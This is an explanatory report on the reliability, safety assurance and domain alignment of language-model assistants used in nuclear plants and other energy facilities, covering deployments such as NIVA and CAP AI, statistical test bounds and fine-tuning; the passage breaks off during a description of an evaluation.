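# Assuring the safety and reliability of language-model assistants in energy and other critical industries

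## What the assistants do in plants and control rooms

Power companies, nuclear operators, process plants and their suppliers have begun to use assistants built on large language models. These assistants are software products that answer questions, draft text or propose steps for a human user. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others, then uses those patterns to write new text.

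Much of the public evidence comes from nuclear power in the United States. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered AI tools in 2026, and most have accepted, according to an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools appeal to plants mainly as help with paperwork rather than reactor physics. A plant must document its compliance with regulations and its response to every problem staff find, even a cracked sidewalk, and the workforce that knows the old records is shrinking. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* reports that plants employ more than 500 workers each, and that defect-report analysis, outage planning and regulatory paperwork can each take skilled teams weeks.

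A language model can shorten much of this work, but its wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. Some equipment in these industries can injure people far from the site, and how easily a wrong answer affects that equipment depends on the assistant's job.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far: the user's question, any standing instructions from the developer, and whatever part of the answer already exists. It then gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

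*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer sets the temperature, *T*. The lower it is, the more probability the most likely tokens get.

In an invented example, an engineer asks a model at what pressure a relief valve opens. When the answer reaches the number, the model (at a temperature of 1, and treating each number as a single token) gives 150 a probability of 60%, 165 a probability of 30% and 180 a probability of 10%. If the engineer asks ten times, about four of the answers will give a number other than 150. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, so the answers agree more often. If the valve actually opens at 165, they are also wrong more often. Lowering the temperature reliably makes the answers more consistent,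 but it does not reliably make them more correct.

The output still varies somewhat even at a temperature close to zero. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, rewording a question changes the token scores, and the supplier may replace the model with a newer one.

This procedure never compares the number with the valve's data sheet. Training tends to make a true statement probable when many texts state it consistently, but the set pressure of one valve at one plant may not appear in any text the model has processed. The model will usually still produce a plausible number. Such output is called a hallucination if it is fluent but either false or unsupported by the sources the assistant was given. Support matters in practice even when the number is correct, because an engineer who receives it without a source cannot tell it from a guess.

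The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the assistant first fetches passages from a chosen document collection and gives them to the model with the question. The model still generates its answer token by token, so retrieval makes an answer supported by the documents more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

### Operational technology and safety functions

Operational technology is the collective name for the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. Engineers commonly describe the distance between the two with the Purdue model, a layered scheme that came out of work at Purdue University in the early 1990s:

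- Level 0 holds the field devices, such as sensors, valves, pumps and motors.
- Level 1 holds the controllers that read the sensors and drive the other devices.
- Level 2 holds the screens and alarms through which operators supervise a process.
- Level 3 holds the systems that run the site as a whole, among them the historian, a database of past sensor readings.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, first the site's own and then the company's.

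Many sites put a buffer zone between Levels 3 and 4. Nuclear plants often add hardware that lets data flow only upward, so the office can receive readings but cannot send commands back.

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Examples include shutting down a reactor, keeping cooling water on the fuel afterwards, and closing a feed valve in a chemical plant when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit. Dedicated equipment, separate from the ordinary control system, performs many of these actions automatically. Its designers assume that the ordinary controls or the operators may already have failed.

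An assistant on the office network therefore cannot switch off a safety function directly, but it can still weaken one through the people who rely on it. For example, a maintenance planner might copy a wrong test interval from the assistant's answer into a procedure. The assistant might also classify a report of a leaking seal on a backup pump as a routine repair, and the pump could fail to start months later. An assistant's place in the Purdue model is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how much harm its errors can do.

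### Five uses, ordered by consequence

It is more useful to sort assistants by what a wrong answer could cause. This gives a ladder with five rungs.

| Use | What the assistant produces | How a wrong answer does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | An answer with pointers to records | A worker relies on the wrong record, or never sees the right one |
| Sorting defect reports | A category, a priority and an addressee | A serious defect joins the routine pile and nobody qualified reads it in time |
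| Drafting | A procedure, work package or safety document for review | An error survives the review and governs work for years |
| Advising operators | A diagnosis or a proposed step for the plant's present condition | The crew treats the wrong fault with little time to recover |
| Acting on equipment | A command | The equipment responds before anyone has checked |

The order is not strict, because a mistake in a safety document can last longer and do more harm than bad advice that the crew spots at once. In general, though, each step up the ladder leaves either less time or one fewer person to catch the model's error before it reaches the machinery.

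### Searching documents

The largest search deployment is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon (2026) made available across the North American nuclear fleet in August 2026. Three industry bodies backed it and chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive solicitation, the company's chief executive told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the participants' roles. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets the industry's own performance standards, sponsored the project, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, and Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, contributed technically.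 Four more power companies sat on the oversight committee.

NIVA currently has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant uses NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports to answer questions, and the Operating Experience Assistant searches for accounts of earlier events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. The retrieval engine is FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. NIVA runs on Neutron, the company's software platform. The company says NIVA applies Neutron's tools to the industry's collective knowledge, while a plant that installs Neutron itself can connect it to the plant's own licensing basis, procedures and maintenance history. NIVA has no connection to plant controls.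 The IEEE Spectrum report, as quoted by Slashdot, says that both NIVA and Nuclearn's rival products report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Every NIVA answer cites its source records, which is an advantage over an unsupported reply, but the source can still be wrong. In their accounts of the launch, Atomic Canyon says Constellation has 26 reactors, while World Nuclear News says 21. An assistant with both texts in its collection could return either figure with a genuine citation. That discrepancy is harmless, but the same thing can happen with two revisions of a maintenance procedure, where the difference matters.

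There is little evidence on how often NIVA makes mistakes. Plants piloted the assistants for six months, but the launch announcement reports no error rate. Nuclear Engineering International cites no test set or count of mistakes to support its claim that earlier field-testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the technology could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations. The plant's owner, PG&E, has instead made claims about speed. Its stated goal was to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

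Some operators have built their own tools. Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle and Farley plants, deployed an operating-experience assistant based on Microsoft's Copilot in June 2025. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports more than 850 active Copilot users by that December. Burkett works in the company's communications department, so this is Southern's own account. A second assistant finds safety procedures and federal workplace-safety guidance, and planners can use it to check that a work package contains the right precautions. Although this assistant only searches, its results feed into a technician's instructions, and an omission could put that technician next to live equipment.

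### Sorting defect reports

Staff at a nuclear plant write a condition report whenever they find something out of order. Someone must then decide how serious the problem is, which regulations it involves and who should deal with it. Nuclearn, a company that two industry veterans founded in 2021, sells a product called CAP AI (for corrective action programme) that sorts and routes these reports. A companion tool handles evaluations under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation that requires plants to check whether their maintenance is working. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* states that roughly half the US nuclear fleet uses CAP AI. It also describes one case in which the two tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, saved engineers over 5,600 hours and kept 99.95% accuracy in "regulatory-critical decision support".

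These figures come from an investor in the company. Taking 87% of 38,000 gives about 33,000 reports, so the saving is ten minutes per report, which is believable for a first screening. If the 99.95% accuracy applies to all 33,000, the software still got about 17 wrong.

Whether 17 errors is a good result depends on which reports they were. Suppose one report in a thousand describes a defect that could weaken a safety function, which makes 33 serious reports in the batch. A program that marked every report as routine would miss all 33 and still score 99.9%. The 17 errors could be harmless misroutings between two departments, or they could be about half of the serious defects. If the 99.95% instead refers only to decisions that matter to the regulator, the claim is far stronger, but a reader needs the number of such decisions to judge it. A plant considering this kind of tool should ask how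 many serious reports were in the test and what share of them the software missed.

Sorting sits above search on the ladder for a related reason. A person who searches has a question in mind and may notice an odd answer, but a report that software wrongly files as minor may never reach anyone who would notice the mistake. Having people screen the minor reports, or a random sample of them, restores part of that protection but takes up part of the ten minutes saved.

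### Drafting procedures and safety documents

Assistants are also in daily use for drafting. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents in a fraction of the usual time. Harter spent four years building the reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's Natrium reactor. He said the tool can get an expert "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but the expert must then examine the result and remains responsible for it. In the same article, TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, said on a tour of the Natrium project in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork, including NRC permits.

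Harter's range is a practitioner's impression of effort saved, not an error rate, but it does point to a difficulty in finishing these drafts. The faults in a language model's draft may be anywhere, in a unit, a cross-reference or an assumption carried over from another reactor type, and they look no different from the sound text around them. An expert therefore can't finish a 200-page draft that is 90% done just by writing the last 20 pages. The expert saves time on writing but has to spend some of it checking all 200 pages closely.

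### Advising operators

On this rung the assistant deals with the present state of the plant, and the line between product and research becomes hard to draw.

Nuclearn (2026) launched a product called Equipment AI in July. It combines sensor data from the plant historian with work orders, operator logs, procedures and design documents to help engineers separate nuisance alarms from real equipment trouble. The company says it is "already live at several nuclear plants" and that teams there respond to alarms and diagnose faults faster. Both reported benefits concern speed, and the seller is the source for both. This use seems to conflict with the IEEE Spectrum statement that Nuclearn's models are kept well away from plant operations. The two accounts are consistent if "operations" means control, since the launch announcement describes a tool that informs an engineer and mentions no means of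 sending a command. But if an engineer dismisses an alarm on the software's suggestion, the software has affected the plant, even if it cannot send commands.

NIVA is also due to get a troubleshooting module. Austin scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but it was still in development at the August launch, with a pilot planned for later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the module is expected to lead staff step by step through equipment problems and suggest likely points of failure, with citations they can check before touching the equipment. Checking a citation works well for a question about what a document contains but less well for a diagnosis, because every cited record can be accurate even when the fault lies elsewhere.

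Research systems go further into the control room. Argonne National Laboratory has developed PRO-AID, which monitors a plant in real time. According to a press account reproduced in Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors*, it combines a form of automated reasoning with language models that alert staff and explain what seems wrong. A team that included engineers from the utility CenterPoint Energy and the grid operator MISO tried GPT models on possible electricity-grid tasks, such as spotting broken equipment and forecasting load. One of its members, Le Xie of Texas A&M University, told Harvard SEAS's *Bringing GPT to the grid* that such a model could serve as a co-pilot but "it's not a pilot yet". His co-author Na Li wanted models that can answer "I don't know" or attach a 50% certainty to a reply. She also called the study a snapshot in time, and newer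 models may well do better on the tasks. They would still need to express uncertainty, because an operator with two minutes to decide needs to know how far to trust the advice.

Companies also plan to add language-model assistants to the simulators that train control-room operators. In October 2026 Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for nuclear operators, announced that they would combine their products. According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary language and the software would build it. The software would also summarise how trainees performed, set quizzes and explain the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn also intends to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators. None of this was in service at the time of the announcement. A wrong command in a simulator moves no real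 valve, but a trainee who learns a false account of why the pressure is rising may carry it into a real control room years later.

### Acting on equipment

No documented deployment is on the top rung. In January 2025, a researcher quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) said that the nuclear industry would not let AI "take control" of reactors, and IEEE Spectrum described the same position in October 2026. Conventional automation has acted on equipment for decades, but engineers can specify in advance what a conventional controller will do for a given input. They cannot write a comparable specification for a language model that draws its next token from a probability distribution.

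The boundary most likely to shift soon is therefore the one below, between finding a record and recommending what to do about it. NIVA's developer intends to offer both functions in a single product, for the same users and probably on the same screen. Good results in document search would be weak evidence that the diagnoses are reliable, so the second use needs further evidence to justify it. For any assistant, the operator and its regulator have to settle what the supplier or the plant must show, and to whom, before the assistant may work on a given rung.

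## What reliability, safety and assurance mean for an assistant

Engineers treat reliability and safety as separate properties, and an assistant can have either without the other. Each needs its own evidence, so a plant's operators have to decide which they are claiming before they start testing.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this established software-engineering definition to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. For equipment that stands idle until needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers usually state the probability of failure on demand instead. An assistant is similar, with each question as one demand. If it fails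 on each question with probability *p*, independently of the others, it answers *N* questions without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 questions and a department asks it 500 a week, it has about a 61% chance of getting through a week without a failure.

A failure is a departure from the specification, so an assistant's reliability depends on what the plant has specified. Suppose revision 7 of the procedure for isolating a pump added a second valve to close, but the document collection still holds revision 6, which the assistant quotes accurately every time. The assistant is perfectly reliable if the specification requires only faithful answers from the collection, but it fails every time if the specification requires the revision in force. The answer is unsafe under either specification, because a technician who follows it opens a pump that is still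 under pressure.

A system is safe for a given use if the harm it can cause stays within acceptable limits. An assistant that refuses 300 of every 1,000 questions is unreliable, but it may still be safe, since an engineer who gets a refusal can usually look the answer up elsewhere and loses perhaps ten minutes. A refusal may itself do harm if the user has no other source or too little time to consult one, such as an operator with two minutes to act.

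An average failure rate hides these differences in consequence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that most failures of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with other software, are benign, while a few are catastrophic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate it separately, as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the expected severity when it does. If safety were averaged with the other measures, good behaviour in 99% of cases could obscure a catastrophic result in the other 1%.

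### Verification, validation and assurance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes verification, which checks the result of an activity against the requirements set for it, from validation, which checks a finished product against its intended use. Its safety and security glossary notes that validation may involve more judgement.

The pump procedure shows the difference between verification and validation. A developer can verify that the search index contains every document on an approved list and that every answer carries a citation. Both checks still pass if revision 6 is on the list. To validate the assistant, the plant would have planners use it on realistic jobs and qualified people compare the resulting work packages with the procedures in force. That comparison should reveal the missing valve.

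Verification also covers less of an assistant than of ordinary software. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that traditional testing assumes deterministic behaviour and a clear rule for judging whether an output is correct, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. A developer can check the index, the access rights and the citation links in the usual way, but cannot write down the correct output for every question.

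Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence others can inspect, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Verification and validation contribute to it. An excellent assistant could still lack assurance, for instance if its supplier keeps the test results private.

For the most critical software, nuclear regulators want evidence about the development process and the competence of the staff, as well as test results. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which brings together eleven organisations from nine countries, takes this position in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The task force considers its positions applicable to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, though most of them concern safety systems rather than office tools. A plant that rents a general-purpose model would struggle to meet them, because it can test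 the model but can seldom inspect how the supplier trained it.

### Random and systematic failure

A relay contact may corrode until it no longer closes, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. They can estimate its rate from the records of many similar relays, and they can protect against it with a spare. If two relays fail independently, each on 1 demand in 100, both fail on only 1 demand in 10,000.

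A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, specification or instructions, and it can recur whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the program has that limit, so a second copy gives no protection and someone has to correct the program.

Software failures seem random even though the underlying faults are systematic. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program's faults are present from the start and do not come from wear, but its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. A probability of failure per input is therefore meaningful even for a program that always treats the same input the same way.

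A language model's random draws add another source of chance, but its errors are still systematic for assurance purposes, because the probabilities behind the draws stay wrong until somebody changes the model, its instructions or the text it receives. In the relief-valve example, where one wrong pressure has a 60% probability, an engineer who asks 101 times and accepts the majority answer will get that wrong pressure about 98% of the time. Voting reduces the random variation around the model's most probable answer but doesn't correct an error in that answer.

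*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in three small language models. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of one model's errors occurred when the ratio gave the water as 1. The model had unnecessarily converted a cup of water into teaspoons. For each of the other two models, a single value in one problem accounted for more than 80% of the errors. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers concentrated the remaining errors even further. Larger models may have different weak spots, and plant records are not school arithmetic. Still, a model that mishandles one unit would pass most tests and then fail every time that unit came up.

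Using a different model as a checker helps, but less than the relay calculation suggests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. There is even less reason to assume independence between two language models that learned from much the same public text.

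### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) that limit how often a safety function may fail. The table gives the limits for functions that a plant rarely calls on. Its last column shows how many failure-free trials would support the upper limit of each level, as calculated in the next part.

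| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Upper limit in words | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel exceeds its limit once every ten years, and the function that should then close the feed valve fails on 1 demand in 200. That failure probability is within SIL 2, and the pressure would exceed the limit without the function closing the valve about once every 2,000 years.

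The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, and covers only dangerous failures. A supplier therefore cannot claim a SIL for a language model alone. Following the development practices that the standard recommends for a level does not prove a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what those practices show.

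### What a failure-free test supports

Suppose a tester puts *n* questions to an assistant and finds no failures. If the assistant fails on each question with probability *p*, independently, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* that would allow a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. The 95% describes the test method, because an assistant that fails more often than 3/*n* would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

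About 3,000 trials without a failure thus support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 support a claim of at most 1 in 10,000. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper limit rises to about 1 in 630.

The test also rejects many assistants that are good enough. An assistant whose true failure rate is 1 in 2,000 questions, half the target of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) chooses the number of trials to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. This takes more trials, and according to the paper, test cases with known correct answers are very time-consuming to obtain.

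*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the clean-run bound to a system that uses language models to translate ordinary prose into SysML, a formal language for describing engineered systems. All 604 trials succeeded, which puts the failure probability below about 0.5%. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the test and to the mix of four models that the researchers used. A trial counted as a success if the output passed a conformance check, but a description can follow every rule of SysML and still describe the wrong system.

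Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that an observer who has watched a system run for some time without failure, and has no prior knowledge of it, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has given 3,000 answers without a failure has roughly a 50% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000, which is six weeks of use at 500 questions a week.

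For the most demanding applications, testing would take too long to demonstrate the required reliability. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than in service.

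An assistant fits that exception quite well. If it takes ten seconds per question, it can answer 30,000 questions in about 83 hours. But Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct. An expert who spends five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Kim and colleagues' method reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a failure rate. It learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more heavily and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also showed that failure rates differed by up to 2.4-fold between models that all scored above 99.9%. The researchers could generate problems and correct answers automatically, but a plant can do this for few of the questions its engineers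 ask.

### When the premises fail

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent, the questions match real use, the tester can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the assistant stays the same.

Repeating questions is the easiest way to lose independence between trials. A tester who asks 300 questions ten times each has 3,000 answers, but if the errors depend mainly on the question, those answers provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. They then support a claimed failure rate closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000. Repeats do show how often the assistant fails on a particular question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful responses to a fixed set of prompts. One small model's estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples per prompt, but about 5% with many, even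 at a temperature of zero. If a plant has a few questions that the assistant must get right, it should repeat those and use new questions for the overall bound.

Failures within a conversation are also not independent. An early mistake becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next answer, so one failure can lead to several more. Tests with single questions therefore give little evidence about the tenth answer in a troubleshooting session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to assistants that start each task in a fresh session.

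Even when every test question is realistic, a test can misrepresent real use if its mix of questions is different. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 routine questions but on 1 in 20 questions about equipment that the plant overhauls only during outages. If outage questions make up 1 in 1,000 of the test questions, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 6,700, and the assistant has a 64% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If outage questions rise to 1 in 10 during an outage, the same software fails on about 1 question in 200.

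Engineers call the expected mix of demands an operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not match this profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate reliability separately for each type of task and weight the results by the profile, so an assessor can recalculate when the mix changes. They also start from a range of prior assumptions and report the resulting range of estimates, which shows the uncertainty. The accuracy of the weights still depends on how well the plant knows what its staff will ask.

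A representative test can still contain too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose again that one condition report in 1,000 describes a defect that could weaken a safety function. A sample of 3,000 reports would contain about three such defects. Even if a program caught all three, it could still, within the 95% limit, miss more than half of the serious defects it meets later. The plant would need about three million ordinary reports to support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. It would do better to deliberately collect reports of serious defects and state a separate claim for them.

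The bound also assumes that graders notice every wrong answer. If they miss 40% of them, 3,000 trials with no recorded errors support a bound of only 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they share the assistant's mistake, for example because they too work from revision 6, the test cannot detect that kind of error however long it runs. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known test of customer-service agents because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 2011 that faster computers had made long tests feasible, so doubts about the testing equipment and the method of judging results now mattered more.

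Finally, the result applies only to the version tested. Changing the model, the instructions or the search settings produces a different assistant, and so does fixing a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, so failure-free trials from before the fix no longer count in full.

A newer model is not always better in this respect. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and also rewording the instructions. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were web research and customer service, so the size of the effect may differ in a plant. The result is still evidence against assuming that a supplier's upgrade is harmless if the new model scores higher.

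Changes to the document collection cause a similar difficulty, because a plant may revise its procedures every week and nobody can repeat 3,000 trials that often. The plant can freeze the model and settings and argue that a new document affects only questions related to it, but the plant then relies on that argument as well as on the trials.

### No safety function, no credit

Engineers usually respond to these limits by requiring less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that never allowed the assumed probability of failure on demand for safety-critical software to be lower than 10⁻⁴. A plant that needed a lower probability of failure had to add separate protection. They later said that no single limit applies to all software, because the evidence for a small, simple program can be much stronger than for a large one.

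The usual position on a language-model assistant is stricter. The plant gives the assistant no safety function, so no protective action depends on it. The plant also claims no credit for it, which means the calculated accident frequency is not reduced for any help the assistant gives. In the vessel example, even if an assistant warned the crew early enough to prevent half of the pressure rises, the official figure would remain one unprotected event in 2,000 years.

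This spares the plant from having to prove that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 or 10,000 questions, because the protection works whether the assistant is right, wrong or switched off. The evidence for the valve and its sensors does not change, and the supplier can update the model without reopening the safety calculation.

However, an assistant can still do harm when the safety case claims no benefit from it. The function that protects the vessel fails on 1 demand in 200 only if technicians test it on schedule. If its valve develops hidden faults at a rate λ of 0.01 a year and technicians test it every *T* years, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, and the probability of failure is about λ*T*/2. With a yearly test, that is 0.005, or 1 in 200. If the assistant gives a planner an interval of four years and the planner copies it into the schedule, the probability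 rises to 0.02. The function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and the vessel goes unprotected once in 500 years instead of once in 2,000. The calculation left out the assistant's error because the assistant had no safety function.

Littlewood and Strigini described a related problem with alarm systems in 1993. An alarm only informs an operator, yet its effect on risk depends on how often it gives false warnings or fails to give real ones, how it presents its warnings, and how well the operator is trained. It is therefore hard to check even that a new system does not increase risk. An assistant that answers open questions can influence its users in far more ways than an alarm can.

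The common reply is that a qualified person reviews the assistant's output before anyone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues accept such a review as a backstop and would require more reliability from systems that act without one. The protection it gives depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the assistant gives a wrong test interval in 1 out of 200 answers and planners catch nine out of ten of these errors, a wrong interval reaches the schedule once in 2,000 answers. If they catch half, one reaches it once in 400 answers. A plant that relies on the review therefore needs evidence of how many errors its planners catch, which testing the software alone cannot provide.

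## Fitting the assistant to its field

Reviewers miss some errors, so a plant also has reason to reduce the number that reach them. Much of that work happens before testing, when the developer aligns the assistant with one technical domain. An aligned assistant uses the field's terms in the field's sense, answers from the documents that currently govern the work, and declines questions outside its intended use. (AI researchers also use "alignment" for the broader problem of making a system act as its developers intend.)

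An invented example shows how each choice matters. A maintenance planner preparing to close up cooling-water pump P-12 after a seal change asks what torque to use on the casing bolts. The correct answer is 300 newton-metres (N·m), the value that revision 5 of the manufacturer's manual gives for lubricated bolts, which this plant uses.

### The written intended use

The intended use defines who may use the assistant, for which tasks and with which data, and which uses are prohibited. In the pump example, it might allow maintenance planners to look up torques, clearances and part numbers in the current manuals, provided they check every number against the cited page. It might also prohibit them from using the assistant to decide whether a damaged pump can stay in service.

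This statement determines several later choices. The collection must include the manual for every pump the planners handle, each citation must open the original page, and the assistant should refuse questions about running a pump with a cracked casing, even if the manual has a chapter on cracks. A vague purpose such as "supporting maintenance" leaves these choices open and gives testers no way to decide which questions belong in the test.

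### The document collection and its versions

A plant's document collection can be too large for people to check by hand. Diablo Canyon's databases hold about 2 billion pages, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, and a vice president at the plant estimates that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year looking for documents. Software therefore has to exclude the wrong documents using metadata, which are recorded facts about each document such as its revision, status, effective date and the equipment it covers.

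Suppose revision 4 of the P-12 manual gave 360 N·m, and revision 5 lowered the figure because the manufacturer switched to a softer gasket. It is better to keep both revisions than to delete revision 4, because an engineer investigating an old leak may need to know what torque the crew used at the time. The plant can mark revision 4 as superseded so that the assistant ignores it unless the user asks about the past. The plant also has to keep the search index up to date. If it rebuilds the index once a week, the assistant cannot find a new revision for three and a half days on average, and presents the old one as current in the meantime.

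Removing near-copies of documents, a common cleaning step, can make version errors more likely. *Towards EnergyGPT* (Chebbi and Kolade, 2025) describes removing exact copies and near-copies from text used to train a language model for the energy sector, which cut one source from about 107 million documents to 94 million. This makes sense for training, where repeated text wastes computing time. But two revisions of a manual are near-copies, and may differ only in a torque setting. If a plant runs the same step on its own records, the software may keep revision 4 and discard revision 5.

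### Vocabulary

Technical fields give some ordinary words special meanings. A "critical" nuclear reactor is one whose chain reaction sustains itself, which is normal during operation. Technical fields also use abbreviations, which a general model's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) may break into meaningless fragments. Atomic Canyon built a tokeniser for its nuclear search models that keeps terms such as "NRC" whole. The company says this tokeniser improved accuracy and efficiency, but the published scores are for complete models, so they do not isolate its effect.

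Plants also have their own equipment numbers and abbreviations. No public text explains what "P-12" means at a particular plant, so training on text from the wider field can't teach it. A developer can instead give the software a list of these terms with their full names, and have it add the full names to each question before searching.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on text or examples from one field. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Full fine-tuning can change all of the weights.

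Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* / *r*) *BA*

where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. EnergyGPT, Chebbi and Kolade's model, starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion weights that anyone can download. In each of its 32 layers, LoRA corrects a table of 6,144 by 4,096 weights, about 25 million in all. With *r* = 32, the correction needs only 32 × (6,144 + 4,096) = 327,680 numbers per layer. The total is about 10.5 million, or 0.13% of the model.

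Chebbi and Kolade trained one version with each method on the same material. About 83% of the training mix came from some 40,000 scientific papers containing 1.8 billion tokens. Most of the rest came from the Pile, a large open collection of English text. The researchers kept about 133,000 of its documents, each of which closely matched at least one reference query written by experts. They also added 1.4% general text to preserve the model's ordinary language skills. Each of the roughly 732,000 training examples paired a passage from a document with the passage that followed, so the model practised continuing energy texts rather than answering questions.

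The two versions and the original model then answered 476 questions about energy. Two experts rated the open answers from 0 to 10.

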